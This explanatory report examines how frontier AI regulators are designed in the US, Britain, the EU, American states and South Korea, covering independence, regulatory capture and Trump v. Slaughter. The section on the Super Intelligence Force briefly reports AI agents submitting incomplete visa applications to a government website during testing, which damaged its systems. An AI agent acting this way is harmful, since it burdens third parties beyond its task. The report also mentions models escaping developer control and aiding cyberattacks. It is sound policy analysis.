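# The institutional design of frontier AI regulators and industry influence over them

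## What does it mean for a regulator to be independent, and what counts as capture?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and a frontier AI regulator is a public body that oversees the companies building them, called frontier developers. There are only a handful of these companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind a draft law that Anthropic sent to members of Congress would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

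For years, developers mostly judged for themselves whether each new model was safe to release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by the summer of 2026 the heads of all three companies wanted outside testing before release and a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models it found too dangerous. They had not settled what kind of body it should be.

A frontier AI regulator sets standards by deciding what a model must not be able to do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, and how to check for it. It tests models or reviews tests that others ran. It may also license models, so that developers need permission to release them. It carries out inspections, investigates when something goes wrong, and penalises violations. Testing before release requires pre-release access, which means that outside evaluators can use a model before the public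 can. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies still granted that access at their own discretion in July 2026, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

Proposals differ widely in how many of these powers they include. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) would let a new American commission make rules, investigate, demand regular reports, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It leaves open whether the commission should license models. Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing before release, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* noted in November 2026. Anthropic's draft is narrower and would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term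 risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree.

### Three forms

The simplest arrangement puts the regulator inside a ministry, a government department headed by a cabinet member (in the United States, an executive department). Officials do the technical work, and the minister can overrule them. Two very different American proposals from 2026 take this form. Anthropic's draft would give the work to the existing Department of Commerce. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the House version would halt advanced AI development until that department had its staff and safety rules in place. So a regulator's form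 is a poor guide to how strict it will be. A common worry about ministries is the dual mandate, where the same body must both promote an industry and regulate its safety.

An independent agency is a public regulator that does not take orders from ministers. It usually has its own budget, and its heads usually serve fixed terms with removal protection, which means that a president or minister may dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Sunstein contrasts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created as an independent agency with several members, with the Environmental Protection Agency, an executive agency under a single head. Americans sometimes call the Environmental Protection Agency independent because it belongs to no cabinet department, but it is not independent in the sense used here, because the president can dismiss its head at will.

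Governments can also combine an in-house body with an independent regulator. Britain has an AI Security Institute, a unit inside government that tests advanced models, and some people want it to become the regulator. Others object that regulatory power would harm its collaborative research with AI companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that the best option might be to keep the institute in government and have its expertise inform a separate, independent regulator.

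The remaining form is the self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for an industry, funded by that industry and supervised by a public agency. It is a kind of delegation, which means handing regulatory tasks such as testing or certification to the regulated firms or to a private body. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A contributor to Lawfare proposed an equivalent for AI in April 2026, and Google took up the structure in June. In July, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily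 at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

Copying FINRA for AI would be difficult, partly because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them (Fortune, 2026). It is also unclear what the new body would enforce. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) observe that FINRA enforces securities laws passed by Congress as well as standards written by brokers, and they find no comparable regime for AI.

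### Independence from whom, and on paper or in fact

A regulator can be independent of politicians or of the industry, and people often confuse the two. It is independent of politicians if no minister or president can dictate its decision on a particular model or dismiss the official who made that decision. It is independent of the industry if developers cannot get the same results through their influence over its funding, its information or its staff's careers.

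The Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-defunct American commission that controlled entry into air transport, sat outside the cabinet departments but, on the usual account, was not independent of the airlines. In 1975 Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, told a Senate subcommittee that he blamed the board's broad discretion and the way the board had used it. He said agencies with such discretion had generally been "influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say the board may be the closest thing to a proven American case of capture. But they call the proof of the airlines' own part in it "elusive", so the example is uncertain.

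Making a regulator more independent of politicians can leave it more exposed to industry. Carpenter and Moss note that when rules weaken inside an agency without a legislative vote, the cause in many cases is the agency's greater independence from the legislature. Politicians who are able to interfere with an agency are also in a position to notice such changes. But political control carries its own risk, because a minister who can overrule an official who favours the industry can also overrule an honest one.

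A regulator's formal independence, which is set out in statute, can differ from its independence in practice. Caputo's *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024) uses the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to show the formal parts. The Fed is funded by interest on government securities, so Congress does not vote on its budget. Its governors are protected from removal and serve staggered 14-year terms, so no single president can quickly replace them all. These protections are meant to stop a president from overstimulating the economy before each election. Caputo also lists informal norms and a professional culture, which appear in no statute. Staggered terms protect independence less than they appear to, because on many American commissions members leave early and most presidents get to appoint a majority within two years.

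Events since then have shown how far independence on paper can differ from independence in practice. From the start of his second term, President Trump dismissed dozens of officials whom statutes protected from removal. Then, on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the removal protection for Federal Trade Commission members is unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission that wields executive power, which includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. An AI regulator of the kind Sunstein describes would at least issue binding regulations. The same day, the Court upheld the removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing that institution's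 distinct history.

Congress still has some weaker tools. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and a statute can require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, though this would slow the commission somewhat. Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise to treat the members of an AI commission as if they had removal protection. The promise would aim to give the commission independence in practice where formal independence is unavailable, but no court would enforce it, so it would last only as long as presidents chose to keep it.

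None of these devices addresses the industry's influence. A commissioner with a 14-year term may still have to rely on a developer's own test results. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that an independent body without a guaranteed right to examine models can evaluate only what the companies let it see. Formal independence from industry can also erode, as it can from politicians. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but critics worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest while the number of public seats stays the same.

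### What capture means

In ordinary speech, a captured regulator is one that does what the industry wants. Scholars have sometimes used the term almost as loosely. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, complained that people abuse the term, and gave its standard loose definition as a process that moves policy away from the public interest and towards the interests of a regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss narrow this definition by requiring that the shift be consistent or repeated and that the industry bring it about by its own "intent and action". The shift can occur in the law itself or in how officials apply it.

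They also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special-interest influence reduces the net benefit of regulation to the public but leaves it above zero. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Suppose a testing rule would be worth 100 to the public, after costs, without developers' influence. If developers persuade the regulator to drop the hardest tests and the rule is then worth 40, the capture is weak. If the rule ends up worth less than zero, perhaps because it keeps new competitors out while the public trusts a meaningless certificate, the capture is strong.

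The test is the effect on the public, whatever the regulator's motives. Carpenter and Moss accept the odd consequence that officials could act entirely for the industry's sake and the result would still count as weak capture, provided the public gained on balance. In their concluding chapter, they estimate that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. This is a judgement from mostly American case studies, not a measured rate. The estimate still matters for policy because weak capture is a reason to repair a regulator, and only strong capture is a reason to abolish or replace it.

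Capture can also push regulation in opposite directions. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 essay shaped the field, worried about incumbents using regulation to shut out rivals. In AI, that would be a licensing rule only the largest developers can afford to meet. Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, where firms make rules or enforcement weaker and cheaper than the law intended. Deregulation might help against the first kind, but where firms have weakened a safety rule, repealing what is left would remove the remaining protection. Carpenter and Moss would rather replace the whole framework.

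### Why a pleased industry is not proof

By their standard, showing capture requires an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn. It also requires evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Capture can be hard to identify in AI regulation because experts name many different goals for it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) found 14 distinct goals in 17 expert interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but experts also named innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. A decision that sacrifices one of these goals may serve another.

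People who allege capture most often skip the third step. If a regulator clears a new model and the developer benefits, the developer may have pressured the regulator. But the model may also have been safe, the testers may have made an honest mistake, or the agency may have become lenient over time without outside pressure. For this reason, Carpenter and Moss call industry benefit alone "deeply insufficient" as evidence of capture. The economist Roger Noll, whom they quote, went further, arguing that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

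Two of their examples show how easily good scholars can infer capture from weak evidence. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to American cotton dust rules once they had complied, and he inferred that the firms now valued the rules as a barrier to new competitors. Inertia or broad public support would also explain their silence. In the second example, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892 advising him to keep the young Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to take the "railroad view of things" as it aged. Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted.

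Industry can also influence a regulator for the better. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, since companies can supply technical expertise and information about their systems that officials would otherwise lack. Influence therefore covers any change that firms bring about in a regulator's decisions, and capture is influence that harms the public.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture may be too strict. Wallach, in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls it "exceptionally demanding" and points out that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may under-diagnose capture, but think over-diagnosis is the more common error. That seems fair for a historian judging an agency, but a legislator designing one cannot wait for proof of intent. Carpenter and Moss accept that practical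 judgements will nearly always rest on inconclusive data.

### The ties that carry influence

Observers can often see the ties through which capture might work long before anyone can prove it. A clientele tie is a lasting relationship in which a regulator depends on the regulated industry for information, political support, staff or careers. The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and firms, in either direction. Carpenter and Moss mention a commissioner at the American telecommunications regulator who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible but unproven in this case.

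Information capture is influence through the technical information a regulator relies on. Firms can control that information, withhold it, or give officials more of it than they can read. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and social networks, without any exchange of favours, and officials may not notice it.

Cultural capture does not fit the strict definition of capture well. Wei and colleagues include cases where companies only take advantage of existing social dynamics, but Carpenter and Moss require the same proof as for any other kind of capture, including evidence that firms set out to shape how officials think. If regulators and AI engineers trained in the same laboratories and see risk the same way, their shared outlook could tilt decisions towards developers for years. The stricter definition would not count this as capture unless firms had deliberately fostered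 that outlook.

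## Who oversees frontier AI now, and how independent is each body?

As of the end of 2026, none of the United States, Britain and the European Union has an independent agency for frontier AI. The public bodies that oversee it sit inside government departments or the European Commission, and the American and British testing units have no statutory basis. The bodies differ most in whether they can require access to a model.

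| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Who can dismiss the head | Funding | Powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Department of Commerce | None in statute | The commerce secretary, and through him the president | About $10 million a year | Tests models, writes voluntary guidelines | Voluntary |
| AI Security Institute, UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None in statute | The department, under civil service rules | Departmental budget, about eight times CAISI's | Tests models, publishes research | Voluntary |
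| AI Office, EU | European Commission | AI Act (2024) and a Commission decision | The Commission | EU budget | Demands information, evaluates models, restricts or withdraws them, fines developers | Legal right, including to source code |
| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general, California | State government | Senate Bill 53 (2025) | The governor for the office; the attorney general is an elected official | State budget | Office receives incident reports; attorney general sues | None; reports only |
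| New office in the Department of Financial Services, New York | State government | RAISE Act, in effect from January 1, 2027 | The governor, who appoints the department's head | The department lives mainly on charges to the firms it regulates | Receives filings and incident reports; attorney general sues | None; reports only |
| Ministry of Science and ICT, South Korea | It is itself the ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | The president | State budget | Writes detailed rules, inspects, orders corrections, fines | Documents and inspections |

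### Britain, the EU, the states and Korea

Parliament never passed an act to create Britain's AI Security Institute, so ministers could close it, merge it or change its remit without a vote. Its staff are civil servants, and a minister cannot simply sack one of them over an unwelcome test result, but its parent department sets its budget and task. The institute cannot license or fine companies, so they have little to gain by lobbying it over a particular decision. But developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and it has no legal means of making a company that dislikes its testing keep cooperating.

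The European AI Office has much stronger powers, though they formally belong to the Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its right of access covers models that a company offers in the EU, but does not give it a general power to check models before release.

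The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a body, by a two-thirds vote. These rules protect well against a national government trying to rescue its own AI company, but less well against the Commission's own priorities, because its AI office has a dual mandate: it enforces the AI Act and runs programmes to help European firms build and adopt AI. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to act.

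American states have passed binding laws where Congress has not. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar and creates a new office inside the state's banking and insurance regulator. Since January 2026, the Illinois Department of Human Rights has enforced a ban on employers using AI in ways that discriminate. The ban applies to companies that use AI in hiring, not to those that build the models. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the laws of these three states, Colorado and Texas will continue to set the baseline for compliance.

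The states also have a kind of independence that the federal government lacks. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their attorneys general, and no governor can dismiss one for suing a developer. But elected officials have to raise campaign money, and AI companies and their investors are wealthy potential donors.

South Korea is the clearest example of regulation by a ministry. Its Ministry of Science and ICT writes the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act, can demand documents and inspect premises, and can fine a company up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The same ministry is also responsible for building up the Korean AI industry. Bae Kyung-hoon, who became its minister in July 2025, had previously run LG's AI research arm. A minister who has built models needs fewer explanations from companies, which is an advantage. But a ministry that wants national growth will often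 agree with companies that want lighter rules, so the rules could end up light even without regulatory capture.

### Washington's testing centre

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026 because President Trump had, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in an order of September 29. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes the centre as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but it has none of the usual marks of an independent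 agency. Its head has no fixed term or removal protection, and its money comes through the department.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days over his past work for Anthropic. The centre tests Anthropic's models, and a former employee might go easy on them, but the firing is a doubtful safeguard against the revolving door. The same administration had earlier put David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan in charge of AI policy, two venture capitalists whose expertise, as Associated Press put it, was in leading tech investments, so ties to the technology industry were not disqualifying in themselves. Dismissing people case by case, rather than under a published rule on past employers that applies to every candidate, lets officials reject people from a company they dislike and accept people from one they favour.

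The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre has had no permanent head since, and the head of its parent institute is also its acting director.

Between the firing and the resignation, the White House took over much of the practical work. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had helped lead the response that spring to Anthropic's Mythos, a model found capable of carrying out cyberattacks. In an executive order signed on June 2, Trump asked developers for early access to their models, and Cairncross implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. CAISI does some of the testing, but developers have no legal duty to submit their models.

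Officials nonetheless intervened over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) criticised the administration for applying its evaluation framework arbitrarily. Londono favours light regulation, but people who want strict regulation have reason to share the complaint. Under a voluntary scheme, no statute defines when officials may object to a model, so developers have no clear legal standard for challenging harsh treatment, and the public has none for recognising lenient treatment.

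Outsiders also lost access to many of the results when CAISI stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for better funding for their examiners, and the request counts against the simple explanation that the industry wants to keep the government uninformed. It could also reflect a preference for one federal tester over many state ones, but the public record doesn't show whether it does.

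In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. In early November Associated Press, citing two former officials, described the arrangement as informal.

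Critics of the move told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both may be right, because a centre near the president can warn him faster, but a company that objects to the warning also has fewer people to persuade.

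The White House replaced Cairncross in November with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. Cairncross had clashed at times with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome rules. A person familiar with the change attributed it instead to his lack of credentials for a cybersecurity job, a doubt senators had raised when they confirmed him. There is no evidence that companies brought about his removal. Still, within weeks, CAISI's officials had lost one of the two people they were meant to report to.

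Keeping the centre wholly under Commerce would not have insulated it from industry either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, over suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure, and the order of events does not prove that the contact caused the transfer. House Democrats are separately investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. These allegations concern chip exports, not model testing, but they involve the secretary to whom CAISI's head answers.

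### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and named Jay Clayton to lead it. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group would answer to the president and his chief of staff. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that it adopted its charter in mid-October.

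According to Hindustan Times, the charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Sacks has returned as an external participant, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice is another.

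Ferguson's seat raises the most important question about independence. Congress designed the FTC in 1914 as a bipartisan commission with some independence from the president, and it enforces consumer protection and competition law against technology companies. Its chairman now helps run a White House task force on the same industry, which may improve coordination but also makes it harder for the commission to take a position on AI that the president opposes.

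The Force has no regulatory powers. It must write a report within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The deadline is February 1, 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or mid-February if they run from the adoption of the charter. The report is meant to address, among other things, whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

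The Force began giving instructions before it had any legal means of enforcing them. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said on October 17 that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk, he gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The government told Anthropic to help the affected bodies repair their systems. Clayton wants companies to act on the commitments they made in a White House accord in September, but the accord is voluntary.

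On December 3, members of the Force met the signatories, and the White House published dates for the companies' commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor. The administration has not explained how it will monitor these commitments. In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role remains for government testing.

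The Justice Department has also set up its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memorandum under which prosecutors should, when the task force asks, notify it before they open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. The task force is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, and it advises on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Notifying the task force can stop two offices from pursuing the same case. It also gives political appointees early notice of any case against a developer, in a body whose remit includes helping the industry.

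Democrats object mainly that none of this is law. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or public relations.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress could replace these arrangements with a statutory regulator, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it probably cannot protect the regulator's leaders from being removed without cause. The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired both Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the dismissal letters cited none of these grounds, only that the commissioners' service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities".

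Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned, which ended his claim. A district court held that Slaughter could return to work, and the appeals court refused to suspend that order. The Supreme Court then suspended it and took the case, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It had to decide whether the removal protection violated the separation of powers and, if so, whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In that 1935 case, the Court had upheld the same protection because it considered the FTC's duties mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and so not really executive. That reasoning had been the legal basis for American independent agencies for ninety years.

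The Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in the president, who must be able to remove the subordinates who exercise it. He found that the FTC plainly exercises that power through its rules, in-house rulings and lawsuits. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* except for its observation that the rule of presidential removal need not cover an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

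Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists agencies whose protections are now in doubt, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Chemical Safety Board. People often propose the first two, or bodies they supervise, as models for AI regulation. The Chemical Safety Board may matter more because it investigates industrial accidents and recommends improvements but cannot fine a company or order it to change anything. If its members have lost their protection, members of a purely investigative AI safety board might not be protected either. However, a dissent does not make law, and no majority has yet ruled on a body of that kind.

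The Federal Reserve kept its protection, but on narrow grounds. In *Trump v. Cook* the Court voted five to four to block the president's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by the three liberal justices and Brett Kavanaugh. The majority held that Trump had denied Cook the notice and the chance to respond that the Federal Reserve Act guaranteed her (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Roberts wrote that accepting the government's arguments would let a president remove a governor "at any time, for any reason" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

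The Court enforced the statute without finally deciding whether the Constitution permits it. National Law Review considers the constitutional question open, and several justices have pointed out how hard it is to reconcile an exception for the Federal Reserve with the rule in *Slaughter*. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Roberts named the Federal Reserve Bank and the federal courts as examples of offices without executive power. An AI regulator could hardly claim the same exception, because a body that licenses models or fines their developers looks much more like the FTC.

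### What Congress can still write into law

*Slaughter* is about dismissal and leaves Congress most of its other tools. A statute could give a regulator a legal right to examine models, set technical qualifications for its leaders, and require it to publish test results by a deadline. A duty to publish would have applied to CAISI's silence in 2026. It would also help against political interference and industry influence, because suppressing a report would break the law, and Congress or a court could take up the violation.

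Guaranteed funding protects a regulator from Congress and from industry lobbying over its budget, but it does little against a president who can choose who runs the regulator. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the bureau's director has to request the money, and in February 2025 Trump's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed none for the coming quarter.

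A body's members are more likely to stay protected from dismissal if Congress gives the body less executive power. A commission that only tested models and published the results would have a stronger constitutional case than one that could block a release, though the Chemical Safety Board's place on Sotomayor's list suggests that even such a commission might not be safe. Congress could then give the power to block releases to someone else. The judge's veto in Anthropic's draft law fits this reading, since no president can dismiss a judge. But a judge can only rule on cases that an official brings, and the president could dismiss that official at will.

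### What the new Congress plans

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The Democrats do not yet agree on who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and look into the causes of incidents.

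The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was reworking it in November to override only weaker state laws and to cover AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes.

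Most of the other proposals would strengthen ministries too. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Senators Mark Warner and Maria Cantwell would both give standard-setting or testing work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of Commerce that houses CAISI. The House draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present allocation. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's framework instead proposes an independent safety agency. The bills with the widest support would thus give emergency power over frontier AI to officials whom the president can dismiss at will, and the current president has said that regulation should not stifle AI.

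Few of them are likely to pass soon. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Trump can veto what passes. National Law Review predicts that oversight will come first, with hearings and demands for documents from early 2027. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The new chairs will have subpoena power, which they could use to make CAISI's unpublished work public faster than any bill could, but only while they stay interested.

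### Europe's own limit on independent agencies

EU constitutional law also makes it difficult to create a strong independent regulator, but for a different reason. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, handed a scheme for equalising scrap-metal prices to two private bodies, one of which was a joint bureau of the firms that bought scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levies it had to pay, and in 1958 the Court of Justice sided with it. The Court held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that courts can supervise, but not wide discretion, because whoever holds that discretion makes policy, and the treaties give that responsibility to particular institutions.

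Lawyers call this the Meroni doctrine, and the Court has since relaxed it. In 2014 the Court let the European Securities and Markets Authority keep its power to ban short selling (betting on falling prices) in emergencies. The legislation set detailed conditions for using the power, and courts could check whether the authority had met them.

A separate EU agency for AI could therefore probably run tests under a fixed protocol, and perhaps suspend a model that crossed a threshold set in law. Deciding whether a new kind of model poses a systemic risk takes much broader judgement. Leaving those decisions with the Commission, as the AI Act does, avoids the legal risk of delegating them to an agency, but it also keeps them with an institution that negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry. The European Central Bank avoids this problem because the treaties make it independent. An AI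 regulator could get the same status only if all the member states agreed to amend the treaties.

The doctrine also gives some protection against industry influence. The scrap scheme that the Court struck down had let companies help regulate their own market, and the same reasoning would hinder any plan to give a private AI standards body wide discretion in Europe.

### A British chair replaced

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority shows how little formal independence can protect a regulator from political pressure. Parliament set it up by statute in 2013, outside ministerial departments, and ministers do not decide its ordinary cases. But in January 2025 its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from a government that wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. The business secretary appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair.

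The timing drew attention because that same month the authority gained new powers to impose conduct rules on the largest digital firms, and Amazon was an obvious candidate for those rules. The authority had also recently examined Amazon's investment in Anthropic and found that the deal did not qualify for a full merger investigation.

The change of chair combined political interference with a tie to industry, since ministers used their control over the post to appoint someone who had worked at a company the authority might regulate. This does not establish capture, because Gurr had left Amazon in 2020, a separate panel decides in-depth merger inquiries, and a government can sincerely believe that a regulator is holding back growth. But other regulators could still conclude from Bokkerink's departure that a chair who resists the government's growth agenda may lose the job. In AI, that agenda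 often aligns with developers' interests.

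## Should the regulator sit inside a ministry or stand apart from it?

Most members of Congress who have drafted frontier AI bills want the Commerce Department to be the regulator. Sunstein, Representative Ro Khanna of California and a committee of the British Parliament want a separate body. Nuclear power and offshore drilling offer some evidence on the choice, because governments have separated safety regulation from industry promotion in both fields.

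### The case for a ministry

Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, delay useful products and affect a country's military position. Weighing those losses against a small chance of catastrophe is as much a political judgement as a technical one. Supporters of placing the regulator inside a ministry think an elected government should make that judgement, because voters can remove a government that chooses badly but can do little about a commissioner with years left to serve.

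Ministries also have access to secret information. Testers have to compare a model's answers with classified facts to find out whether it could help someone design a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the American testing centre, set up a joint task force with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments to test models for such risks. But a government can also give security clearances to an independent agency's staff, as it does at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Sunstein suggests that his commission might consult the secretaries of defence and state in certain cases and produce a classified version of its first report on AI risks, due within 90 days.

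Speed is a stronger argument for putting the regulator inside a ministry. A minister can assign existing staff to a new problem within days, while a new commission needs a statute, nominees, Senate votes and usually a quorum. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, could not decide cases for about five years from January 2017 because it had no quorum. Several generations of frontier models would be released during a gap that long at an AI regulator.

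A minister also has more political weight than the head of a small agency. The heads of the largest developers can speak directly to presidents and prime ministers, and a cabinet member has the access to answer them. An agency head may learn of an agreement between a company and the government only after it is made. Ministers can also coordinate testing with export controls, government purchasing and intelligence work.

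### The case for independence

The main argument for independence is that governments find it hard to keep promises about future decisions, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government free to change its mind can end up worse off than one bound by an earlier commitment, because people plan around the expected change.

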